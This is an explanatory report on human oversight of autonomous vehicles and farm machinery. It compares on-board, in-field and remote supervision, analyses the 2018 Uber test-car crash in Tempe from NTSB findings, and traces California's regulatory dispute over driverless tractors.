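# Human oversight of autonomous vehicles and machinery: on board, in the field and from a distance

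## Three places for the human, and how to compare them

Human oversight is the work people still do when software steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle or machine by itself. They watch the machine, respond to its alerts, take the controls when the software cannot handle a situation, and retrieve the machine when it gets stuck. Farm tractors, mine trucks, robotaxis (taxis without a driver) and driverless freight trucks all need some of this work. The person can be aboard the machine, near it, or far away. Moving the person farther away may save labour, because one person can then oversee several machines, but it also changes how soon anyone notices a failure and what they can do about it.

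### One tractor, supervised three ways

A tractor, for example, might pull a cultivator (a frame of tines that loosens soil and uproots weeds) up and down a field and turn by itself at the end of each row.

In on-board operation, a person sits in the cab and either drives or watches the automation, ready to take over. They can feel the tractor lurch, hear a bearing squeal, look back at the tines, and press the brake directly. The drawback is that each tractor needs its own person on board for as long as it works.

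In-field supervision takes the person out of the cab but keeps them at the work site, close enough to reach the tractor within minutes. They might wait in a pickup at the field edge or do another job. *New Levels of Automation Take Efficiency to New Heights*, from the farm-machinery maker Case IH, describes a harvest in which the driver of a combine harvester also manages an unmanned tractor and grain cart from the combine's seat. Alternatively, one supervisor in the field manages several such rigs.

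In remote monitoring, the person sits in the farm office or further away and follows the tractor over a data link. They know only what the cameras and sensors send. *Remote Observation of Field Work on the Farm* (2021) tested three camera views of a cultivating tractor and found that observers needed all of them. The front view showed row ends, obstacles and the weather. The rear view showed whether the cultivator was working properly. At one point the observers saw no rock in the field, but they did see a patch without the rows visible elsewhere. A supervisor with only a front camera could follow the driving but miss bad tillage.

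Remotely monitored machines can also run unwatched for hours. Craig Rupp, founder of the tractor-automation company Sabanto, told Farm Equipment in late 2022 that the company's tractors had run for 48 hours without a break in 480-acre fields, and that between 9 p.m. and about 6 a.m. nobody was watching them.

### Where the person is and what the person does

People in the same place can have different tasks. Someone in the cab may drive, or may be a safety operator, who watches an automated vehicle and intervenes when needed but does not routinely drive it. Someone in an office may only respond to a machine's alerts, or may drive it using pedals and a video screen. Definitions also differ on where a remote driver can be. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* that one widely used definition includes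 a person inside the vehicle, as long as that person is not in the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls. Other definitions place the remote driver outside the vehicle.

That definition comes from SAE International, an association of engineers, which also publishes the best-known scale of vehicle automation in its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2 the software handles part of the driving and a driver supervises. At Level 3 the software does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over, with at least several seconds' notice. At Level 4 the software can also stop the vehicle when something fails. At Level 5 the software does the same without being limited to set conditions.

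These levels assign roles without specifying where the driver sits. A Level 4 vehicle may accommodate a driver aboard, a remote driver or no driver, according to the technically equivalent international edition, which iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* reproduces in part. The roles describe what people are expected to do, so a driver who stops looking at the road still counts as the driver, and the level is no evidence that anybody is watching. The level can also change during a journey. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) notes that a vehicle running at Level 4 stays there if a remote person assists it, but drops to Level 1 or 2 if that person has to drive it.

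SAE's scale also falls short for the tractor because it covers only driving on roads open to the public. Many off-road machines automate other work too, and *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) treats that work as integral to the machine's use and safety-critical.

Farm-machinery makers have their own scales, and at least one scale includes the person's location. Case IH's *Five Categories of Automation for Agriculture* starts with guidance, in which the tractor holds its line while an operator runs it, followed by coordination between machines and implements. In the third category, the tractor drives itself while the operator stays in the cab and attends to the implement. The fourth, "Supervised Autonomy", has unmanned vehicles and a supervisor in the field. The fifth, "Full Autonomy", allows supervision from somewhere like the farm office, or by artificial intelligence.

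The Case IH scheme provides useful vocabulary, but it ties a machine's capability to its supervisor's location, and each can change without the other. A tractor does not become more capable when its supervisor walks from the field edge to the office. A five-level scheme for off-highway equipment, which Peter Bleday of the hydraulics supplier Danfoss presented in 2023, has the same problem. In Power & Motion's *The 5 Levels of Autonomy in Off-Highway Equipment*, the example of the top level, "unsupervised automation", is the driverless mine truck, even though people in distant command centres monitor those trucks as needed. The Case IH scheme also doesn't show what a farmer can buy from the company. Case IH's *A Technology Framework for Agriculture Automation*, its current American page on the subject, covers guidance, implement control, automatic settings and a fleet-tracking app, but has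 no category for unmanned vehicles.

### Monitoring, assisting and driving from a distance

The fullest account of the tasks a distant person might do is the control centre framework that Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) present in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*. They compiled it from the research literature and meetings with vehicle makers and fleet operators, and had not yet tested it in real operation.

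In their terms, remote monitoring means checking a vehicle's status and surroundings without controlling it. Remote assistance means giving the vehicle high-level help while its software keeps driving. The person classifies an unknown object, approves a manoeuvre the software has proposed, or suggests a path, as Waymo's remote staff do for its robotaxis. Remote driving means steering, accelerating and braking over the data link in real time. Wolf and colleagues add a fourth task, remote intervention, which means giving brief commands that override the software without driving the vehicle, such as ordering it to stop or releasing it to start again.

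The line between assistance and driving matters because it decides who is responsible for the vehicle's motion at a given moment. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* summarises the industry's view that a remote operator without a steering wheel cannot be the driver, so the computer must be. Shi and colleagues reject the steering wheel as a test. They divide the vehicle's software into sensing, planning and acting, and ask which of these uses the person's input. Suppose a car's software cannot tell whether a dark patch ahead is a shadow or an obstacle, and a distant person turns a desk-mounted wheel to show that they would steer around it. The person has assisted if the software treats that movement as information about the patch and then plans its own path, but has driven if the movement goes straight to the steering. This test is clearer than checking for a wheel, but an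 outsider cannot apply it without knowing how the vehicle's software works.

Assistance can be dangerous even when the software keeps the controls. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which a person marks an area as drivable and the software therefore disregards an object it had detected. Its collision avoidance may then fail, so they require the person to keep watching until the vehicle is back within the conditions it was designed for. BSI (2023), the British national standards body, goes further and counts watching from beyond line of sight as remote driving if the watcher must be ready for immediate, safety-critical intervention. That definition would include someone in an office who must be ready to press a stop button.

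German law has also changed. Wolf and colleagues had to delete remote driving from the German version of their framework because it was illegal at the time. An ordinance that took effect on 1 December 2025 now provides a legal basis for it, according to *Remote Driving*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Shi and colleagues say the ordinance lasts five years.

### From fault to recovery

The response to a failure follows the same steps in all three arrangements. A person or an automated system detects the fault. An alert reaches a person, unless that person noticed the fault first. The person works out what is happening, then sends a command or takes the controls. If that is not enough, somebody has to go to the machine. The three arrangements compare roughly as follows for the tractor.

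| Step | In the cab | At the field edge | In the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sight, sound and feel, if the person is paying attention; software | Sight and sound at a distance; software | Software, or whatever the cameras show |
| Alerting | A signal in the cab | Phone or radio; the person may be busy with other work | Data link; the person may be busy with another machine |
| Understanding | Usually quick, since the person has been there all along | Partial until the person walks over | Slow: the person builds a picture from video, maps and status data |
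| Acting | Direct use of the controls | A stop command, or full control after climbing in | Commands only, and none if the link is down |
| Reaching the machine | Already there | Minutes | As long as a recovery crew needs to travel |

The first row does not separate faults the software detects from faults it misses, and this difference affects every row below. The software can stop the machine and send an alert when it detects a fault, but only a human observer can start the response to one it misses, such as the uncultivated patch. The person in the cab has the best chance of noticing these missed faults, and the person who waits for alerts has almost none. Wolf and colleagues partly address this problem with a fleet manager, who follows many vehicles at once and calls in a remote operator when one behaves oddly without reporting a fault. The remote operator handles one vehicle at a time.

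A remote overseer is at the greatest disadvantage when a fault leaves only seconds to respond. According to earlier work cited in *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), asking a distant person to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds is unsafe because the data link adds delay and the person needs time to reorient and react. This limits remote help to vehicles that are moving at less than about 10 miles per hour or have already pulled over.

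Remote help therefore depends heavily on the machine's ability to stop first. In Wolf and colleagues' framework, the vehicle stops and its software sends a request. The operator then clears it to continue, gives it another manoeuvre, or shuts the automation down. If the automation is shut down, the fleet manager sends a field operator to the spot.

### When stopping is safe

A safe stop is the state, usually a standstill, that a machine enters when it cannot continue. Road-vehicle standards call this a "minimal risk condition", which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle may reach it by pulling off the road or by stopping in its current path.

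For a tractor in an empty field, halting is nearly always good enough. Nothing is following it and nobody needs to get past. The farmer loses working time until someone attends to it, and that is usually all. (The field does have to be empty, or the software has to detect whoever is in it.)

In a traffic lane, by contrast, a vehicle that stops suddenly may be hit from behind. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes to a standstill with a human-driven car close behind. They took the starting positions and speeds from drone recordings of real traffic on a straight city street and ran hundreds of scenarios. Any immediate, substantial braking to a standstill produced high collision rates. The driver behind can often anticipate a stop for a red light or a pedestrian, but cannot see that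 the car ahead has lost its radio link. Gentler braking gives that driver more time, but it also lets a car with nobody in control roll further, perhaps out of its lane. The simulation covers only forward motion on one street, so it shows that the hazard is plausible but does not give a crash rate for any real fleet.

A stop can also go wrong when a remote operator has been helping. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, consider a car that a remote operator is guiding through roadworks its software cannot handle. If the link degrades halfway through, the operator can no longer control the car, and the software is outside the conditions it was designed for, so neither can be relied on to choose a good place to stop. They propose permitting remote operation only where the vehicle can still carry out an adequate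 stop without the link. Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the vehicle always reaches its stop safely, which is reasonable for a tractor in a field but doubtful for a car on a fast road.

### Two measures of labour

The supervision ratio is the number of machines for which one person on duty is responsible:

12 tractors ÷ 3 supervisors = 4 tractors per supervisor.

Human hours per machine hour counts all the time that people spend on driving, watching, answering alerts and recovering machines, and divides it by the hours the machines work. If one person watches four tractors through a ten-hour shift and a recovery crew spends two hours freeing one of them:

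(10 + 2) ÷ (4 × 10) = 0.3 human hours per machine hour.

A tractor with a full-time driver scores 1 on both measures.

The maximum supervision ratio depends partly on intervention time, the share of a machine's working hours during which it needs a person's attention. Bleday estimated that supervised off-highway machines can do their job 95 to 97 per cent of the time, and otherwise stop and alert the operator. This is a supplier's rule of thumb, not a measurement. At 5 per cent, each machine needs three minutes of attention an hour, so 20 machines would take up all of one person's time. In practice the limit is lower, because requests overlap. If ten such machines need help independently of one another, two or more will need it at once about 9 per cent of the time. A shared cause, such as a storm or a network failure, makes overlaps far more common.

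Colley and colleagues tested how people handle overlapping requests by giving 23 participants between one and four at once from simulated cars at roadworks, with 120 seconds to resolve them all. Participants could handle several at once, but their performance got worse, and pilot tests had already shown that four were very demanding. Trained operators might manage more, but the simulation left out transmission delay, which real operators have to cope with.

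The supervision ratio and the human time per machine hour do not always change together. The combine driver who minds a single grain cart adds only a few minutes of human time per machine hour, because the driver spends the rest of the shift harvesting. One office supervisor responsible for ten tractors through a ten-hour shift adds 0.1 human hours per machine hour. If a two-person crew also spends five hours of that day driving out to stopped tractors, the figure doubles to 0.2, while the supervision ratio stays at ten.

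## A person aboard who did not intervene: the Uber test-car crash of 2018

A person on board can catch faults that the software misses, but only while they are watching. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat, with the brake and steering wheel in reach and a clear view ahead. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash to fractions of a second.

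### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It had been driving itself around a test loop for about 19 minutes and was doing about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. The operator's phone, at the bottom of the centre console, was streaming a television show.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the console |
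| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
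| 1.5 | Returns to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Returns to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts steering left |

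The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors tracked Herzberg all the way, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second pause because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. During the pause, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. When it ended, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use, and the software was designed not to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

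The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. The car was coming out of a curve when its radar first detected her, and even a careful driver might not have seen her then. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on the straight and Herzberg was 243 feet away, within a driver's normal field of view. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car short of her. The margin was probably a little longer, because a braking car covers less ground than one holding its speed. Herzberg appears in the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much farther than the camera could.

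About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the software signalled that it was disengaging, and the operator took the controls three seconds later. She could handle a fault that the software announced early enough. The alert before the crash gave her only 0.2 seconds, so she had to notice that fault herself.

### From two people to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and stood ready to take over. The other, the "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual, such as an unexpected manoeuvre by the software. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. A new tablet had reduced note-taking to one or two touches while the car was moving, and the company told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more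 test cars. In the terms used for the tractors, the change cut on-board labour from two human hours per machine hour to one. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

The NTSB concluded that Uber removed a safeguard when it removed the tagger, who was officially there to take notes but could also spot hazards and remind the operator of their role. The remaining operator also had more to do, and occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

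The extra workload does not explain this crash. The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its records show that she did not touch it in the last 19 minutes. The tagger's absence probably mattered more. A colleague observing the drive would have made it harder for her to watch television throughout a shift, and might have looked up in time to shout a warning. Neither effect is certain, because the tagger would have had a laptop to look at and no brake pedal.

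With the tagger gone, Uber's main check on an operator's attention was a camera facing the driver's seat. Managers told the NTSB that they reviewed footage infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a possible violation, and they kept no record of how often. Even so, these reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

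The footage from that evening shows what a review might have found. The operator was looking down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road, one lap earlier. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes.

The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

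### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

The NTSB used the term "automation complacency" for people's tendency to monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails. The operator had completed the Tempe loop 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Each uneventful lap made looking away seem safer.

The Board cited a laboratory experiment that isolates this effect, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Volunteers at a computer flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. For some volunteers the system's reliability stayed constant, while for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers checked less when reliability was constant,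 even if it was low. They caught about 33 per cent of the missed faults, compared with about 82 per cent when reliability alternated.

A second part of the experiment, which bears on Uber's staffing decision, found that volunteers who only had to monitor were efficient at catching faults the automation missed, however reliable it was. Volunteers had trouble when they combined monitoring with other work, and Uber had just combined two jobs. The result offers limited reassurance, though, because the sessions lasted 30 minutes and even the better automation missed one fault in eight. A test car may go for days without a dangerous mistake, so its operator gets far less practice at catching one.

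An operator who looks up also needs time to take control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph and occasionally asked them to resume control. The median driver took about four and a half seconds when simply watching and about six when reading, and the slowest took more than 20. These requests were not urgent, and people react faster in an emergency, but a design that gives the operator 0.2 seconds' warning relies entirely on the operator having already noticed the danger.

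The operator may be harder to excuse than the laboratory volunteers, who were trying to watch and failed. She had started a television show before the car reached the public road, which looks more like a decision than a lapse, and the NTSB called her longest look away deliberate. It also described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Both descriptions can be true, because reliable software makes attention drift and also makes breaking the rule seem harmless.

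### When safety operators do intervene

Safety operators may have prevented other collisions, so the Tempe crash does not show that they are useless. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, yet the company's records from September 2016 until the crash contain no other collision with a pedestrian while the software was driving. The records do not show whether the software or the operators handled those encounters.

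*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) provides better evidence that a person aboard can step in, though from a different kind of driving. It analyses 183 occasions on which a safety driver in the car took control from a remote driver steering from a desk in Las Vegas. The 25 remote drivers were still gaining experience with the system, made by Vay, the company where Hans works. They drove about 14,300 km in 648 hours, so a safety driver stepped in to correct a remote driver's mistake about once every three and a half hours. The remote driver had reacted late to other road users or obstacles in 38 per cent of the interventions, drifted out of the lane in 22 per cent, and braked late for signs and signals in 19 per cent.

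These figures show that an attentive person on board can recognise another driver's mistake in real traffic and override it. They show much less about how well someone would supervise reliable software, because a trainee who errs every few hours keeps the safety driver alert. Vay's remote drivers also announced what they were about to do, so the safety driver could act as soon as the car did something else. Uber's software gave its operator no such announcements. Vay's cars averaged 13 mph and drove only in daylight and dry weather, which left more time to react than there was in Tempe.

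The data also contain only the mistakes that safety drivers caught, so they don't measure how often drivers missed one. Hans and Adamy say it is unclear whether the mistakes would have become dangerous if nobody had intervened.

Safety drivers' interventions fell steeply over each remote driver's first 400 km and then levelled off. Remote drivers with under 200 km of experience braked too late for a sign or signal about once every 165 km, compared with about once every 1,270 km for those with more. This improvement is good for remote driving, but it makes the safety driver's job more like the one in Tempe, with long stretches in which no intervention is needed.

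Several companies are testing driverless shuttles in Singapore. In CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026), safety operators reject the idea that they "sit there and do nothing". Their duties include learning to drive vehicles with the steering wheel on the left, unlike ordinary cars in Singapore, and giving feedback on how the vehicle performs. The transport company ComfortDelGro (2026) also expects its operators to monitor the system, watch the surrounding road and take manual control when necessary. Researchers from LKYCIC, a Singapore research centre, rode with an operator who kept her hands just below the steering wheel throughout. Such duties give the operator something to do, but some, like giving feedback, resemble the tagging that Uber added to its operators' workload, so it matters whether operators do them while the vehicle is moving.

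On 5 November 2026, a child stepped off the kerb in front of an autonomous shuttle that was turning left. According to the regulator's preliminary account, reported in *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* (Chen, 2026), the vehicle had been tracking the child and began to brake and steer away by itself. The operator then took over, kept braking and steered farther from her. The account doesn't establish whether the software alone would have avoided hitting her, but the operator was evidently watching, and the software had already begun to respond. In Tempe, the operator was not watching and the software did not begin to respond until it was too late.

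Taking over can also go wrong. The Straits Times attributed another shuttle's January collision with a road divider to human intervention. Before the Tempe crash, an Uber operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. CNA's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA’s first report* (2026) gives Singapore's official total up to December as seven incidents, with no injuries or deaths. This is a good start for the trials, but the count cannot measure how many other incidents the operators prevented.

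### Uber's failings and the limits of the role

Much of what went wrong in Tempe was particular to Uber. Other developers did not have to copy its one-second pause or its software's failure to retain a pedestrian's earlier positions. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, which left the operator as the only safeguard when that software failed. Uber did this because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on, varying Herzberg's movements and assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

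Uber also lacked a safety division and a formal safety plan. It corrected many of these faults before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. It left the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause, and again put two people in each car, with the second now explicitly responsible for watching the road as a backup. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in that seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two hours. It also restricted testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, which may have improved safety as much as any of the changes inside the car.

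The role itself makes it hard to stay attentive. Uber caught 18 operators using phones, so the Tempe operator was not an exception, and the NTSB had found inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes, in Florida and California, involving ordinary drivers of partly automated cars. The monitors aboard Tesla's robotaxis and the observers in driverless-truck cabs face the same difficulty. Training does not remove it, as the Tempe operator had completed at least three weeks of training, including practice with dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians.

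Checking an operator's attention takes far less staff time than adding a second person. If a supervisor reviewed 15 minutes of video from every ten hours of driving, the review would add 0.025 human hours per machine hour, compared with a full hour for the tagger. Uber already had the cameras, and a review of almost any few minutes of that evening's footage would have shown an operator who kept looking down, though it would not have provided a second person to watch the road that night.

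## California's rule that a tractor must have an operator at the controls

The Tempe operator was at the controls and still did not brake in time. Section 3441(b) of Title 8, California's workplace safety code, requires all self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Manufacturers and growers have tried since 2018 to change the rule so that the operator could work from the field edge or an office. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, enforces the code and advises on changes. A separate Standards Board, whose seven members the governor appoints, decides whether to adopt them.

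### What the rule requires

Berg (2022), writing for Cal/OSHA in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*, traced the first version of the rule to about 1960, although people usually describe it as a 1970s law. Berg dated the present wording of its main sentence to 1977. According to the farm-news service Agri-Pulse, the rule was meant to prevent tractor rollovers and to stop drivers from jumping off moving machines, which had killed or injured field workers. Agri-Pulse has also described it as a ban on driverless tomato harvesters.

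The operator may work from somewhere on the vehicle other than the normal driving seat if they can start it, change its speed and stop it from there. They must also be able to steer from there if the vehicle goes faster than 2 mph or needs more steering than the ground or a furrow provides. On a seedling planter moving at 2 mph or less, a stop control at the operator's workstation is enough.

One exception lets the operator leave the machine if it is guided by a furrow, rather than steered by a driver, and travels at no more than 2 mph. The operator must have a good view of the machine's course and of any employees nearby. They must also stay within 10 feet of the controls and be able to reach them without climbing over anything, so a supervisor in a pickup at the edge of the field would not qualify. At 2 mph a machine covers about three feet a second, which is slow enough for a person on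 foot to keep up and pull the throttle back.

Under the rule, each moving machine needs about one hour of human labour for each hour it runs. Economists have modelled the cost of this labour for farms in Britain and the United States. The rule requires the operator to be stationed at the controls but does not mention attention, so an operator could watch television in the cab while the tractor steered itself and still meet this requirement.

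### The first petition

In November 2018 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers filed Petition 571. It asked the Board to let automated farm equipment run without an operator aboard, as long as people used it according to the manufacturer's instructions. Manufacturers would therefore have set most of the safety conditions.

Berg (2019) recounts in *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441* that Cal/OSHA asked the association for a copy of such instructions, a list of places where the machines were used commercially, and injury data. The association supplied none of these, explaining that the data did not exist and that no existing machine worked as ISO 18497, the international design standard for automated farm machinery, required. Stavros Vougioukas, an agricultural engineer at the University of California, Davis, told Cal/OSHA that self-driving farm vehicles still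 needed a human driver aboard. He doubted that their sensors would reliably protect a worker who fainted or stepped out from behind a tree.

A driver aboard does not guarantee safety either. During the same evaluation, Cal/OSHA staff visited a mushroom farm whose vehicles all had human drivers. The farm was testing proximity alarms after a fatal collision in 2018 between a large vehicle and a worker on foot.

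The Board's staff were more concerned that the rule did not fit the new machines. Kernazitskas (2019), in *Petition File No. 571 Board Staff Evaluation*, gave the example of GUSS, a driverless orchard sprayer made in California. One remote operator supervises up to ten sprayers through onboard cameras, and the sprayers have no onboard controls where an operator could be stationed. Kernazitskas recommended an advisory committee to work out how to regulate such equipment. The Board refused the petition without ordering a committee (Cal/OSHA Standards Board, *Amended Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board*, 2019).

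### Monarch's trial

The next petitioner, the Californian start-up Monarch Tractor, had a field trial under way. It made a 40-horsepower electric tractor that drove itself using cameras and satellite positioning. On 6 August 2021 Cal/OSHA granted the company a temporary experimental variance, which is permission to depart from a rule to test an alternative. The variance covered three tractors at two vineyards in northern California, at speeds of up to 3.1 mph, and ran for up to five years in three stages.

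| Stage | Length | Where the person is | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 500 hours or one year, whichever is later | On the tractor | Rides along as a trained operator |
| Two | Another 500 hours, with all four seasons covered by the end | On site, off the tractor | Checks the video twice an hour and at every obstacle alert; can stop the tractor |
| Three | The rest of the term | On site, off the tractor | Monitors the video, with no set interval |

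Stage two could have saved a lot of labour. If each half-hourly check took one minute, a tractor would need about 0.03 human hours of routine attention per machine hour, plus time for alerts. Emergency stops would have reduced the saving, because the remote operator had to speak to somebody at the tractor before restarting it, so another person had to be there or go there.

The tractor's software was mainly responsible for protecting people. It had to give a warning when it detected someone 16 to 33 feet away in its direction of travel, brake when they were 7 to 16 feet away, and stop before anyone came within 7 feet. If the tractor failed to brake, the remote operator was supposed to stop it. At 3.1 mph the tractor covers about 4.5 feet a second, so without slowing it would go from the 16-foot line to the 7-foot line in about two seconds. That gives the operator very little time to respond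 to an alert, look at a video feed and press a button, and there would be no alert if the cameras missed the person.

Monarch filed Petition 596 in December 2021, a month before Cal/OSHA let the trial enter stage two. The company asked the Board to allow driverless tractors across the state under conditions based largely on the variance. It reported 590 hours of autonomous operation, 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. By June 2022 it was reporting more than 1,300 hours without an accident, injury or close call, according to Agri-Pulse.

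This is too little to establish a safety record. With no injuries in 1,300 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about one injury every 430 hours, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a tractor working 1,000 hours a year would injure more than two people a year. The number of detections is also weak evidence of safety, because it leaves out anyone the cameras failed to detect. In addition, a trained operator was aboard for the trial's first 500 hours.

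Cal/OSHA staff found a bigger problem when they visited the trial on 17 February 2022. No workers remained in the field where Monarch was testing its tractors. Berg wrote that this defeated the purpose of the variance, which was to find out whether the tractor would avoid workers.

The terms of the variance may have contributed to this. They allowed trained workers in high-visibility vests to enter the field but did not require them to be there, so hours in an empty vineyard counted as much as hours near a crew. A single close call, in which somebody had to move quickly out of the tractor's way, could block progress to the next stage. Monarch therefore had little to gain from running its tractors near people, though Berg did not say who had removed the workers or why. He wanted Cal/OSHA to revise the terms, but in 2024 the agency was still dismissing the trial because no workers had been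 in the fields.

### The second refusal

In *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, Kernazitskas (2022) again recommended a committee. He noted that the rule did not specify whether someone monitoring a tractor from a laptop or phone counted as being at the controls. Berg thought the rule clearly prohibited employers from running a self-driving tractor without an operator at the controls unless they had a variance.

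The Cal/OSHA Standards Board sided with Berg and rejected the petition by four votes to three on 16 June 2022 (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). In its *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board*, the Board called new rulemaking premature while the trial continued and told its staff to follow the results.

Several members also objected that neither trial vineyard had a union. David Thomas, the Board's chair at the time and the leader of a construction union, argued that workers who can lose their jobs at an employer's whim will not complain. If he was right, Monarch's record is weaker evidence, because the variance relied partly on workers to report close calls.

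### The memo of August 2024

Cal/OSHA changed its position in August 2024, when its new chief, Debra Lee, accepted in a memo to the Board that farms could use driverless tractors as long as no workers were in the danger zone. Berg's 2022 interpretation of the rule had made no exception for empty fields.

The new reading depends on Cal/OSHA having authority only over places of employment. A field with no employees present is not a place of employment, according to an account in The Mendocino Voice (2026) that draws on Angela Godwin, Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner. The operator rule then protects nobody, because there is no driver to be crushed in a rollover and no worker on foot to be hit.

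This makes in-field supervision possible for some jobs, but the supervisor is usually an employee too, so they would presumably have to stay out of the danger zone while the tractor moved and stop it before walking in to clear a blocked implement. Bonterra Organic Estates is testing six robots that work at night across 200 acres of vineyard near Hopland, using ultraviolet light to control mildew on the vines. Nobody rides them, but a person in the field controls them. Godwin considers this work consistent with the empty-field reading. Cal/OSHA has not confirmed that, and the answer may depend on how close the person stands.

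Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau, the state's main farmers' organisation, told Rice Farming that many types of farm work need people nearby, which restricts the use of autonomous equipment. For example, workers who harvest lettuce and broccoli or lay irrigation lines walk beside the machinery.

For fields with people in them, Lee recommended that a committee consider only machines under 500 pounds and 20 horsepower that move no faster than 2 mph. She reasoned that such machines were unlikely to injure bystanders. The old furrow exception had the same speed limit but also required a person to stay within 10 feet. Lee's proposal relied on low weight and power instead.

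The limits would exclude most of the machines in the dispute. Monarch's tractor had twice the permitted horsepower, and Bonterra's robots weigh about 900 pounds each. The Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* gave the speed of commercial models as 8 to 12 mph. Joseph Alioto, who had become the Board's chair that June, objected that a committee limited to so few vehicles would not be effective. Berg replied that the state should begin with the safest technologies and expand from there.

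### Four options and almost no injury data

The Board created the committee in November 2024 and let it set its own scope. Its 26 members came from unions, manufacturers, farms, universities and state agencies, and they met three times in 2025. For the May meeting, the Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting Agenda* (2025) listed as a topic how many tractors one operator should manage, which the existing rule effectively limits to one.

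Late in 2025, Board staff set out four options:

- allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields with people, much as Lee had proposed;
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, in a scheme loosely based on California's rules for self-driving cars;
- require Cal/OSHA to approve autonomous equipment before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses;
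- make no new rule for now, and rely on variances.

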